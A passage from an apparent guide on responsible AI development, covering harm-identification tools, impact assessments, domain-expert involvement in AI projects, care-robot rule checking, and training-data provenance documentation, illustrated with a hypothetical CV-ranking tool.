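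The questionnaire is better at finding harms that don't start with a component. Smith and colleagues' categories would not prompt an engineer to think of the manager who reuses old scores to plan redundancies, or to ask whether the retailer needs the tool. Engineering definitions of harm can also be narrow. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, limits hazards to physical injury or damage to health caused by a malfunction, so unfairly rejecting a job applicant would not count as one. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommends broadening the definition to cover harm from how people and vehicles interact, such as a driver who stops paying attention because the automated assistance seems more capable than it is.

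Smith and colleagues also assume that a team can set a safety threshold, the hardest number to choose, but don't cover how. An aircraft engineer can start from the distance at which two aircraft become dangerous to each other, but the retailer has to decide how many good applicants the tool may wrongly exclude. That is partly a question of fairness and law, so the team will need advice from people who know those fields. The paper is a proposal with illustrative examples, and Smith and colleagues don't consider its list of causes complete. A sensible team would use both methods, with the product manager supplying harms from the impact assessment and the engineers and data scientists tracing each one to its possible causes.

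### Getting help from tools and language models

Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the harm. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who build prototypes by writing prompts for a language model. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing prompts, but three of the four with that expertise did. The sample is small and comes from one company, but prompting has let writers, designers and lawyers build AI applications, many of whom have never seen an impact assessment.

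Farsight puts a warning next to the prompt. It compares the prompt's meaning with news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and displays the closest matches. A language model also generates a list of possible uses of the application, who might be affected and how they might be harmed. The user can view this list as a branching diagram and edit or add to it. If the retailer's developer typed a prompt for scoring CVs, the tool might show news about biased hiring software before the developer had written any code.

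The ten employees gave the researchers' design ideas average ratings of 4.1 for AI-generated uses, 3.8 for AI-generated harms, and 2.4 for a display of the latest AI incidents. Wang and colleagues then tested Farsight with 42 people who build prototypes. They measured how well participants could identify harms without the tool, which is a more demanding test than asking whether they liked it. Participants were better at this after using Farsight, and they paid more attention to indirect effects and to the people who would use the application. They also found Farsight more useful than existing resources, though it doesn't help anyone reduce the harms it lists.

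*AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies product managers and designers, who may know the users well but find an engineer's plan hard to assess. In the paper's tool, an AI developer describes the planned system in blocks, one for each stage of development. A colleague then reviews each block using a short checklist. The colleague can also create a persona, such as a 55-year-old applicant returning to work, and GPT-4 simulates the persona's concerns about the plan. Few tools support the planning stage, and even fewer connect technical and non-technical staff.

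The researchers recruited 18 practitioners and formed six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. Each developer wrote three plans, based on real AI incidents with the names removed. The product managers and designers then looked for harmful design choices in the plans under three conditions: a Google document containing a table from Microsoft's Harm Modeling framework, AI LEGO without personas, and AI LEGO with personas. Each task took about 15 minutes.

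With the full tool, participants found an average of 5.6 problems, compared with 1.9 in the Google document. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which tool had produced each answer, rated the harms found with the full tool as 15% more likely to occur. The severity ratings did not differ significantly.

The difference in the number of problems is large for a small study, but its importance is unclear. The median likelihood rating was 3 on a four-point scale for both the full tool and the Google document. The two raters' initial severity scores agreed only weakly, though they later settled their differences. Because the plans came from real incidents, the researchers could have checked whether participants found the harm that happened, but they measured only the number, likelihood and severity of problems. The team members were strangers who worked in separate sessions, so the study can't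 show how colleagues would argue over the results.

Farsight uses a language model to draft the list of harms, which the user then edits. In AI LEGO, the model generates concerns and a person decides whether they point to a harm. Wu and colleagues chose this approach to keep people engaged and accountable, and to limit the effect of the model's biases. Some participants said the personas might not capture the complexity of real people's experience. The researchers present them as a starting point that can't replace talking to the people affected.

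Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4 and would probably write longer and better lists, but those lists still depend on the information the team provides. A model given only the scoring prompt has no information that recruiters stop reading after 20 CVs, or that managers keep old scores. A user researcher could learn both by spending a day with the recruiters. A fluent draft may also discourage the team from arranging that visit, because the form already looks complete.

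### Late and empty assessments

A common objection is that teams fill in these forms too late to change anything, or only for show. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, most of them using interviews. Earlier research found that teams often neglected fairness when they first defined a problem, but several studies from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that consider biased data and effects on marginalised groups at that point. Lateness may therefore be less of a problem than it was, at least by practitioners' own accounts. Recent studies still report worries that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise, that its ownership is unclear, and that models change faster than the documents.

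*Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* is a copy of Microsoft's template completed in New Zealand for a 2024 pilot of a chatbot that answers questions about government services. Whitman, Atkinson and Garland, who filled it in, were a security chief who also handled AI governance, a technical lead and a business analyst who worked on prompts. They named the head of AI and a senior lawyer as reviewers. The form puts design, development and testing in August 2024, before a demonstration on 11 September. It also lists existing features and a demo video, so the team was still working on the assessment after it had built something, though it may have started the assessment earlier.

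A reviewer would have had reason to question several answers. The team rated the chatbot's task as moderately complex, although Microsoft's example of a complex task is a system that generates prose from users' prompts. The team ruled out audio output in one answer but planned speech for the next release in another. The list of languages still contains the placeholder "[INSERT]". The released copy may be a draft, and it doesn't show whether the reviewers had seen it. The New Zealand authorities also withheld the table of harms under a rule protecting frank opinions, so outsiders can't judge the most important part of the form.

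The usual reply to the objection is to make decisions the team cares about depend on the form, as Microsoft does with its reviews before development and release. If the retailer adopted the same rule, a team that skipped the assessment would miss its pilot date, which would make the missing form much harder to hide. A hurried team could still get a poor form approved if the reviewers were hurried too.

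It helps to turn the answers into tasks. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a separate document for software projects, is meant to produce items for a team's backlog, its list of remaining work. It also states that an assessment can't certify that a system is completely safe or fair. To carry out the plan to read ten random CVs from outside the top 20, the retailer's product manager could ask an engineer to add them to the recruiters' screen by a set date before the pilot. The reviewers could check that the CVs are there before approving the pilot.

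## What domain experts flag and how their advice reaches the design

A specification for the retailer's ranking tool would not mention the managers who keep old scores, so someone who knows about them has to tell the engineers. Narayanan and Schoeberl describe several kinds of domain expert who could do this. Some know the setting where people will use the system, or which of its parts an attacker could exploit. Others know the law, and still others are social scientists, such as user researchers and human factors specialists.

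Some of the most detailed examples of what experts notice come from projects in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 10 AI developers and 7 domain experts in June and July 2025 for *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*. The interviewees' eight non-profit projects covered education, health, farming and law across seven countries and 18 languages.

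### What each kind of expert notices

People who know the setting can spot differences between where a team builds a system and where others will use it. ReadAI, a pseudonym for one of the eight projects, listens to children reading aloud and picks out their mistakes. The team made its training recordings with noise-cancelling microphones, but children take the reading test in noisy places. The model did badly there, and the team had to collect its recordings again. Domain experts had helped with the first round, but that wasn't enough to prevent the error; someone also needed to record at a real reading test first.

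Experts working on VetBot, which advises Indian farmers about their animals, found that questions about lambs returned treatments for goats. In Tamil a goat is *aadu* and a lamb is *semmari aadu*, and the software that looked up the answers did not distinguish the two terms. The answers would have looked sensible to an engineer who speaks no Tamil. To reduce such errors, several of the projects keep their reference material in English, even though their users write in other languages.

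Narayanan and Schoeberl suggest that people who know how a system can be exploited can advise on defending it against attack. For example, if a recruiter warned the retailer's engineers about keywords hidden in white text, the engineers could strip out any text that a human reader couldn't see. A developer on one of the health projects noted that a model's protections against dangerous requests can break down in languages other than English. Malicious users can exploit this, and the model may also miss a suicidal message phrased as a local metaphor.

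Users of PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Africa, mix English with local languages, so ready-made software could not reliably work out what their messages were about. The team labelled about 100,000 past messages and trained its own classifier, which gives each new message an emergency score and routes it to either a language model or a person at the helpdesk.

A good product can be useless if it doesn't follow legal and official rules. Teachers in India submit their lesson plans to supervisors as official records, so they wouldn't use a plan from Shiksha Copilot, an AI planning tool, unless it followed their state's format. Telangana's format differs from Karnataka's. Domain experts explained these rules to the developers, who built the formats into the tool. Indian law prohibits revealing the sex of an unborn baby, so ASHABot, a WhatsApp assistant for Indian health workers,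 rejects questions about it. An engineer from a country where parents routinely ask this at a scan might think the question harmless.

User researchers and human factors specialists study how people use a system once they have it. One framework in the CSET matrix recommends telling users when a system's performance gets worse. Narayanan and Schoeberl point out that an engineer can build the channel for these warnings, while a user experience designer can shape them so that people notice them. The ASHABot team assumed that health workers who already used WhatsApp would need no training, but many needed it, and the team now provides training when it expands to a new district. CataractBot answers questions from eye surgery patients and accepts voice notes, which elderly patients with poor sight prefer to typing.

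### From a remark to a change in the design

An expert's concern has to go through several people before it changes the design. Someone first asks the expert for concerns or shows them something to react to. Someone then writes the concern down as a requirement, and an engineer turns it into a test or a limit on what the system may do. Finally, a person with authority over the product accepts or rejects the change.

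FarmerChat, a farming adviser used in India and three African countries, shows most of this path. Farmers speak to it, and a single misheard word can spoil the question, for example if it hears *masoor*, a red lentil, as "mushroom". A requirement to "understand farmers" would be too vague to test. Working with domain experts, the developers trained a language model to recognise farming terms, such as those for crops, pests, diseases and units, which make up about a fifth of the words farmers use. They also prepared accurate transcripts of real recordings. Whenever a new speech recogniser comes out, they run it on the recordings, calculate an "agree score" that penalises mistakes on those terms, and then choose the best recogniser for each language.

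Experts can also flag problems without a new test. When the state of Rajasthan introduced payments for families with a baby girl, ASHABot couldn't answer questions about the scheme. Experts on the project noticed this from user feedback and conversation records, and added the policy to the reference material themselves. ASHABot and CataractBot email these records to their experts every day, so the experts don't have to guess what might go wrong.

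A team can also drop a concern without anyone formally rejecting it. VetBot's staff reported that farmers in Tamil Nadu used local words, including several for "fever", that the system didn't recognise. The developers added the words to the model's instructions, but the list kept growing, and eventually they asked farmers to use standard Tamil. FarmerChat had a similar problem with Bhojpuri speakers in Bihar. Its team worked with speakers to compile a glossary that converts Bhojpuri words into Hindi, which the models handle better. Both teams understood the complaint, and their responses differed largely because FarmerChat had more money to spend on it.

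Experts are still useful after a model passes the test. Narayanan and Schoeberl want them to help validate models, because an expert can tell whether a model has met its requirements at the expense of something else that matters. A speech recogniser, for instance, could identify every crop name correctly but respond too slowly for a farmer standing in a field. For this reason, FarmerChat's developers abandoned one cheaper way of adapting their language model.

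### Rules for a care robot

A concern most easily loses its meaning when it is turned into a requirement. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-stage process for turning such norms into rules that software can check. Its example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define the robot's tasks, which include assisting with a pasta dish and calling for help after a fall.

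The process begins with a list of what the robot can sense and do. A camera lets it detect a fall but also raises questions of privacy. A duty of care means that a robot able to notice an emergency should have some way of summoning help. In the next stage, ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users choose the principles that matter and find a practical stand-in for each. For the user's autonomy, the stand-in is agreement, which the robot can check by asking and listening to the reply. The group then writes rules, each with a trigger, a response, often a time limit, and any exceptions. The paper gives three:

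- R1: At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes. If the user is busy, remind them later.
- R2: If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: If a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes. If the person doesn't agree, do not call within those 4 minutes.

The third stage uses software to look for conflicts, redundant rules, gaps and excessive restrictions. It finds two faults here, though each rule looks reasonable by itself. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, R2 requires a call by the third minute but R3 forbids one until the fourth. R3 also forbids a call when the user is unconscious, because they can't agree to one.

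Calinescu and colleagues suggest removing the conflict by cutting the ban on calling to one minute. They deal with the other fault by applying the ban only when the user is responsive and doesn't agree. The robot therefore needs a new way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response. A lawyer or carer could have pointed out that unconscious people can't consent, but only an engineer could estimate what it would take to detect unconsciousness reliably.

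The one-minute ban applies even when there is no fire, so a person who slips, feels fine and refuses help has much less protection from an unwanted call. The paper doesn't discuss this drawback. An exception for smoke alarms would have kept the longer ban for ordinary falls. Calinescu and colleagues present their fix as one option among others. Their process has the people who contributed the rules help resolve such faults, and this case shows why an engineer shouldn't choose the simplest fix without them.

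In the fourth stage, engineers build the rules into the robot's training data and into guardrails, which are software that blocks forbidden actions while the robot is running. The paper's description of the guardrail for falls leaves out whether the user is responsive, a distinction the earlier checks had added. The guardrail blocks the call for help unless the user agrees or a more urgent rule applies, so a robot built from this description could fail to call for help when the user is unconscious.

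The last stage checks a model of the robot's design against the rules. In the paper's example, the engineers' design lets the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The software shows them the fault to correct by producing a sequence of events in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls and takes more than four minutes to call for help.

Calinescu and colleagues observe that people without technical training often propose rules that no available technology can follow, while engineers overlook subtleties in the rules they receive. Even a simple idea like consent can be hard to implement, because a person may give it for weeks at a time while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second. If the group can't agree, a necessary ability is too expensive, or the robot is no longer useful without its objectionable features, the project is cancelled.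 Calinescu and colleagues regard this as a good result because it keeps a harmful machine out of use.

The paper illustrates its process with a prototype but doesn't measure whether teams that follow it build better robots. The method also suits some concerns better than others. Software can check whether a robot called for help within four minutes, but a rule for judging whether advice to a struggling teacher was good is much harder to write.

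### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

A three-person team at a private American university faced this problem while developing InstructAI, a chatbot that gives teaching advice to the university's staff. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's work. Szymanski joined the team for 12 weeks between June and August 2025. She observed its work for 70.8 hours, read its messages and documents, and interviewed the developers and the experts. The experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, who help instructors with classroom problems.

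The study identifies four practices, each partly a response to a shortage of time or data. The first was finding workarounds to collect expert conversations, which the team wanted for training the model and judging its answers. The team staged some consultations with four volunteers instead of recording the centre's daily ones, because recording might have discouraged instructors from coming or changed what they were willing to talk about. The transcripts were full of filler and took a lot of cleaning. The team then built a simulator in which a chatbot played an instructor with a problem and the expert typed replies. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, produced more than 130 conversations.

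This was still too little data to train a model, so the team used augmentation, generating 1,000 synthetic conversations that resembled the real ones. The team had no time to evaluate these directly before training and looked only at what the trained model produced, so no expert had approved most of the training data.

The third practice was to write the evaluation criteria together with experts. Experts could not read every conversation, so the team planned to have a second language model score the chatbot's answers against written criteria. The developers drafted criteria from advice they found online but found them too generic. The project manager guessed that such criteria would rate six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to about nine. The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who edited the draft, compared the second model's scores with their own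 opinions and tried out the chatbot.

The experts disagreed with some of the judge's scores and tried to fix the wording that had caused them. But they couldn't rerun the judge during the session to test new wording, so they made only small edits. One expert suggested changing the criteria live and seeing how the scores changed. That seems worth the small effort, given how much the team relied on the judge afterwards.

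Finally, the team used experts, developers and the automated judge to evaluate the chatbot. Experts started by rating whole conversations and explaining each rating, but this proved too tedious. The developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones, although small changes to the instructions could still alter the scores. They gave less importance to criteria on which nearly every answer scored perfectly, because these didn't help them tell two models apart. That makes sense for comparing models, but such criteria may still be essential for deciding whether a chatbot is safe to use, and experts would be the right people to judge that.

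Experts found the work tiring. One expert could get through only two or three simulated conversations at a time because the problems were repetitive, and suggested speaking instead of typing. Because the experts knew little about AI, several kept judging the chatbot in workshops where they were supposed to judge the criteria. For many it was their first design session of this kind, and some wanted to see the criteria beforehand to relate them to their own work.

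The experts also worried about what would happen to their knowledge. One described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though it might take the expert's job. Most doubted that a chatbot could replace them, since instructors confide in them about problems that could damage a career. They took part out of curiosity, for the pay, and because they trusted the university. They would have felt less comfortable helping a commercial company, so a company that copied the team's methods might get less candid help.

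The study covers one team at one institution and ended before the chatbot went into general use, so it can't show whether the experts' contributions improved the chatbot's advice. Its strength is that Szymanski watched the team make its decisions. A developer interviewed months later might well have remembered only that experts wrote the criteria.

### Cost, time, data and conflicting norms

The university's experts were a short walk away and willing to help, but many companies can't count on that. The review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues found that good domain experts are expensive and have little time. In two of the studies, responsible AI teams wanted experts to help evaluate a model, but their budgets were too small and their schedules didn't match the experts'. Engineers usually can't order a doctor or a lawyer to take part, so they have to pay them or rely on their goodwill.

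The experts' work also tends to grow. For Shiksha Copilot, teachers had to review about 800 lesson plans in each of six grades, or roughly 4,800 plans, for every state that uses the tool, and again whenever the curriculum changes. One of the project's experts thought this workload threatened the project's future. ASHABot forwarded questions it couldn't answer to local experts over WhatsApp, then combined their replies. The replies often arrived after the health worker had looked elsewhere or left the patient without an answer. A similar arrangement worked better on CataractBot, because patients expect a surgeon to be busy and can wait.

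Dennison and colleagues report that the projects checked for inaccurate and plainly dangerous answers but lacked the time and money to check for subtler bias about caste, culture or identity. The teams had people who understood these subjects, so they skipped these checks more because of their priorities than because they didn't know enough.

Confidential data is an especially common obstacle in medicine. Every healthcare study in the review by Deng and colleagues describes developers who struggled to share internal data with clinicians because of privacy and compliance rules. Experts who can't see the data may miss the errors the team hoped they would find. CataractBot offers a partial solution. It removes details that identify a patient before sending a question to the language model, but keeps age and gender because they affect the answer. A team could prepare records for an outside expert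 in a similar way, although it might sometimes remove details the expert needs.

Experts and companies may also disagree about what counts as good work. For *Integrating ethics in AI development*, Arbelaez Ossa, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 people with experience of AI in healthcare, including 13 with a medical background and 12 with one in ethics. Several thought developers often started with the technology and then looked for a medical problem to apply it to. One technical expert gave the example of a model that predicts a patient will die within a week. It may be accurate enough to publish, but a doctor needs to know earlier, when the patient's condition begins to deteriorate. A team that asked a doctor at the start could, for example, require the model to give a minimum number of days' warning.

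Other conflicts are harder to settle with a better specification. Software companies often release a product early and improve it as complaints come in, but one digital health expert in the study objected that people's health isn't something to iterate on. A policy expert wanted the medical community, not developers, to decide what counts as reliable enough, as it already does for statistical methods in medical research. Interviewees also worried that companies would put profit or efficiency before patients. A product manager who accepts a doctor's objection may have to delay a launch and deal with the consequences, which the doctor doesn't face.

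*AI Ethics beyond Principles* makes the related argument that medicine's long experience with ethical principles doesn't transfer easily to AI development, because the two are very different social practices. It adds that software developers often ignore their existing professional codes, possibly because of poor training and intense competition. A doctor who joins an AI team may therefore assume that the whole team recognises duties that the engineers have never had to observe.

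This evidence is suggestive but limited. Between October 2021 and April 2022, Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues interviewed people, mostly in Europe, about their reactions to imagined scenarios. They recorded what experts feared but did not watch teams settle disputes. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, January 2026) still described the ethical thinking of medical AI developers as far less well understood than the views of clinicians and patients.

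### Whether experts have a say

A more serious criticism is that teams treat experts as a source of data and give them no influence over the product. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers who built AI for places with few resources. The developers saw experts such as farmers and radiologists as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the experts, and some regarded them as lazy or corrupt.

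Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, found a similar pattern in 112 academic papers about building machine learning systems. The papers often left "expert" undefined, seldom looked for knowledge beyond formal education and professional certificates, and tended to use experts for tasks such as labelling data. By that standard, a farmer who can tell from experience why a lamb is sick might not count as an expert. The choice of experts also affects the results. Díaz and Smith cite earlier research in which different communities labelled the same kind of hate speech data in significantly different ways, so a team that writes only "labelled by experts" doesn't tell readers whose judgement its model has learned.

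Díaz and Smith found papers by searching for words in titles, and a paper may leave out discussions that shaped the design. Even so, much of the criticism fits the teaching chatbot. The consultants supplied conversations and helped with the criteria, and then developers and an automated judge took over. But the criticism applies much more to the consultants' role than to the project as a whole, because the person who set the project's direction and coordinated its requirements was also an expert in teaching.

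Some of the projects that Dennison and colleagues studied gave experts real control. Doctors check every CataractBot answer before a patient receives it. Court translators who use an AI translation tool do most of the work themselves and remain responsible for the result, which a judge must approve. These experts can stop a bad output, but they can't necessarily change the system that produced it. The projects studied may also treat experts better than average. Dennison and colleagues chose non-profit projects already in use, and two of the four researchers had helped build three of them, although neither took part in the interviews.

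Szymanski and colleagues propose several ways of giving experts more influence. Consent forms should specify whether the team will use a contribution for training, evaluation or deployment. Agreements modelled on licences could restrict use of the contribution, for example to research or one organisation. Experts who shape a model might receive authorship, acknowledgement or a share of the rights, as well as an hourly fee. They should also review the system at regular checkpoints and learn enough about AI to question the project's aims.

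Szymanski and colleagues derived these proposals from their observations and have not tested them. With a consent form, experts would know what will happen and could decline, but they would have no influence after signing. A licence would help an expert who feared that the university might later sell the chatbot. A checkpoint could have changed the product directly if the experts had seen the 1,000 synthetic conversations before the team trained the model on them. That review would have taken more of their already limited time, so a team might have to show them only a sample.

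Another proposal is to make the adviser part of the team. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, want ethicists to work alongside the developers of medical AI and help them deal with ethical problems as they arise. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues think it may be better to start with managers, including product managers, because developers don't usually decide why a company builds something. They cite a survey in which developers felt responsible for ethics but said they could do little without support from senior leaders. An ethicist working with the developers would face the same limit, so the company would also need a manager who is obliged to respond to the ethicist's objections.

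Deng and colleagues describe a proposal for formal review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects, where outside experts could examine high-stakes decisions. They found that such boards are rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to the team's daily work. Even the strict process for the care robot, which requires a project to halt when any stage fails, doesn't specify who in the company has the power to halt it.

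## Recording where training data came from

An engineer who joined the teaching chatbot's team later could not tell from the files that nobody had checked the 1,000 synthetic conversations before training, so somebody has to write such things down. Provenance is the recorded origin of data: who made it, how the team obtained it, under what licence or consent, and how anyone changed it afterwards. Most of this takes minutes to record when the data arrives, but a year later the contractor who ran the download may have left and the website may have changed its terms.

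### Why the origin matters

A company accused of infringing copyright may have to tell a court what it trained on. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that the company had used so few. The law is also unsettled. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* describes 13 bestselling authors who want to appeal a ruling that Meta could fairly train on their work without consent, and who point out that rulings on the question already differ. Until the courts agree, a team that knows where each file came from can at least remove the disputed ones and keep the rest.

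People usually consent to particular uses of their data. Someone who sends a CV to a recruitment agency expects employers to read it, but may not expect a company to train software on it. The team can't tell from the file which uses the person agreed to, so it needs a record of them.

The origin of data can also explain a model's mistakes. Amazon cancelled an automated hiring system that amplified the technology industry's gender bias, one of the cases that led Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues to propose a standard way of documenting data (*Datasheets for Datasets*, 2018). *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise metal markers that differed between hospitals. Because some hospitals had far more pneumonia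 than others, the markers helped predict the diagnosis, but the model did badly on scans from new hospitals. A team that had recorded which hospital supplied each scan could have discovered the problem by keeping one hospital's scans out of training and testing the model on them.

If a copy of a training example ends up in the test data, the model can score well on the test by remembering it. When someone withdraws consent, the team has to find every copy of that person's data and every model trained on it. Deleting a file doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so the team may have to retrain the model.

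### A datasheet for 6,000 CVs

Gebru and colleagues took the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a document describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet for datasets is a list of questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the order of the work. Dataset creators read all the questions before collecting any data, so they can spot problems early, and then answer each group when they reach that stage. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

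Suppose the retailer's team assembles 6,000 CVs to train its ranking tool, because its own records cover only two regions. It licenses 3,000 from a recruitment agency and scrapes 2,000 from people's personal websites. It has a language model write the other 1,000 as synthetic CVs, five variations on each of 200 agency CVs, adding career breaks and unusual layouts. Twelve recruiters then score all 6,000. Gebru and colleagues address every question to "dataset creators", so the last column of the table is a suggestion.

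| Question group | Part of the retailer's answer | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | To train a tool that scores CVs for call-centre jobs; the retailer paid for it | Product manager |
| Composition | 3,000 licensed, 2,000 scraped and 1,000 synthetic CVs; few from people over 55; some job histories could identify a person | Data scientist |
| Collection | Agency applicants agreed to let employers see their CVs; nobody notified the website owners; the synthetic CVs derive from 200 agency CVs | Agency, data engineer, lawyer |
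| Preprocessing and labelling | Engineers removed names and photos but kept the originals; each recruiter scored 500 CVs | Data engineer, annotation manager |
| Uses | Scoring applications for call-centre jobs in Britain, but not choosing people for redundancy | Product manager, domain experts |
| Distribution | The licence forbids sharing the agency's CVs outside the company | Lawyer |
| Maintenance | An engineer deletes a CV within 30 days of a request; the agency's licence ends in December 2028 | Data engineer |

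The team has to follow up on the collection answer, because the agency's applicants agreed to let employers see their CVs, and that consent may not cover training. The data engineer can't settle this, and the lawyer can't either without the wording that the applicants saw. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators to reproduce that wording, but only the agency has it. The retailer would do best to ask for it before signing the contract, because the agency will have less reason to search its files once the retailer has paid.

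The synthetic CVs describe nobody, but each was made from a real person's CV. If that person withdraws consent, the engineer may have to delete the original and its five variations. When the agency's licence ends, the engineer may have to delete all 1,000 synthetic CVs. Someone who read only "1,000 synthetic CVs" in the record would not learn of either problem.

Gebru and colleagues tried an early version of the datasheet with product teams at two large US technology companies and found that the teams tended to avoid its separate section on legal and ethical considerations, so they moved that section's contents into the stages where each issue arises. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about compliance with questions of fact. An engineer can state whether people were told that their data was being collected, and a lawyer can then decide whether the notice was good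 enough.

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge several limits of datasheets. Dataset creators can't foresee every use of a dataset, and they often lack the demographic details needed to check it for bias. A datasheet may also expose a company to legal risk, which gives the people writing it a reason to be vague. It describes the collection as a whole and isn't meant to track the provenance of each record, so the retailer's engineer would need separate documentation to find the five variations of one person's CV.

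*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) observes that the maintenance questions cover support in general but not the security of the dataset. The retailer could add questions about who can alter the files and how the team would notice if someone inflated the scores of certain CVs.

### Speakers, repairs and stages

The datasheet records that twelve recruiters scored the CVs, but little about who they are. Data statements, a format Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets, describe the people behind the data in more detail. The first version has nine elements, including the reasons for choosing the texts, the language variety and the demographics of the speakers. Gebru and colleagues note that Bender and Friedman also saw value in recording annotators' native language or social background. If all twelve recruiters grew up speaking English,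 they may score clumsy phrasing harshly. That could harm people who write English as a second language, a group the retailer's impact assessment had already listed as at risk. The annotation manager is best placed to collect these details but should publish them as summaries, because full descriptions of only twelve people could identify them.

McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe in *Data Statements* how they revised the data statement format. In May 2020, 38 practitioners from 16 countries wrote data statements and reviewed one another's in a three-day online workshop. They brought 29 datasets, just over half of them in varieties of English. The researchers used the feedback to improve the format, compared it with datasheets to find remaining gaps, and published a second version with a guide. This was a better trial than most documentation formats get. But the participants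 were volunteers from the field, apart from one legal scholar, so the workshop is poor evidence that a busy product team would write good statements or that an outsider could understand them.

Neither format records in detail how the team cleaned the data. In *Data Readiness Report*, Afzal, Rajmohan C and colleagues at IBM Research in India (2020) propose a document that does. It contains measurements of quality, such as missing values, outliers and mislabelled examples, and the data's lineage, which is the sequence of repairs people made. Software produces most of the report, while a person fills in basic facts such as the source and any restrictions on use.

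Afzal and colleagues divide the checks among three people. A data steward looks for bias, checks that values fall within acceptable ranges and monitors the data's lineage. A subject expert reviews the labels and suggests repairs, and a data scientist examines the statistics. At the retailer, the report might show that an engineer filled in 300 missing employment dates by guessing from the dates on either side. A data scientist who later found that the tool scored career breaks strangely would know to check those dates, because the guesses could have erased some of the breaks. The report would be less helpful on consent, because the software can't determine what a CV's owner agreed to.

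In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020), Hutchinson, Smart and six colleagues at Google divide a dataset's record by stage of development. They treat the dataset as a piece of engineering, give it the same series of documents that software developers write, and name the main roles for each.

| Document | Questions it answers | Main roles | Possible entry at the retailer |
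|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Is data needed, by whom and for what? | Requirements owner, stakeholder, reviewer | CVs from all regions, at least 10% with career breaks |
| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? What are the trade-offs? | Design owner, domain expert, reviewer | Scrape websites because the agency has few Scottish CVs |
| Implementation diary | How did the creators carry out the design, and what surprised them? | Data creator or labeller | 300 agency CVs arrived without dates |
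| Testing report | Does the data meet the requirements, and is it safe to use? | Data scientist, adversarial tester | Only 6% have career breaks, so the data fails |
| Maintenance plan | How will errors and outdated data be found and fixed? | Maintainer, funder, bug filer, data contester | Review in January and July |

The main advantage of a design document over a datasheet is that it records the team's reasons. A datasheet can tell a newcomer that 2,000 CVs came from websites, but the design document also explains why the team thought it needed them. If the agency later finds more Scottish CVs, the team can drop the scraped ones, which removes the consent problem. Hutchinson and colleagues want people to write these documents as they work, because developers who build datasets in a hurry tend to invent justifications afterwards.

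Five documents are a lot for 6,000 CVs. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that careful data work is often an unpaid burden added to people's existing jobs, and that the field gives little credit for it. They base their argument on a comparison with software engineering and don't measure whether the extra writing is worth the effort. A small team could keep one file with five headings and a named person for each.

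### Keeping test data out of training data

Data leakage occurs when the way a team collects, samples or prepares its data creates a link between the inputs and the right answers that won't exist in real use. The model relies on this link, so it looks better in testing than it is. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton (2022) gathered 20 reviews of research that uses machine learning. Every review reported leakage, and the errors affected 329 papers in 17 fields, from radiology to computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

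If an engineer at the retailer split the 6,000 CVs at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, the synthetic CVs would cause leakage. The 200 original CVs and their 1,000 variations make up a fifth of the collection, so about 240 of the 1,200 test CVs would come from this group. Each is closely related to five others, and the chance that all five would also be in the test set is about 1 in 3,000 (0.2⁵). Nearly all of the 240 would therefore have a related CV in the training data. If the tool scored 95% of the 240 accurately but only 70% of unfamiliar CVs, its overall accuracy would be 75%, five points higher than its expected accuracy on new applicants' CVs.

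Kapoor and Narayanan propose a model info sheet, in which researchers make three arguments.

- The test data had no contact with the training data at any step. The retailer's engineer could argue this after putting each family of CVs entirely on one side of the split.
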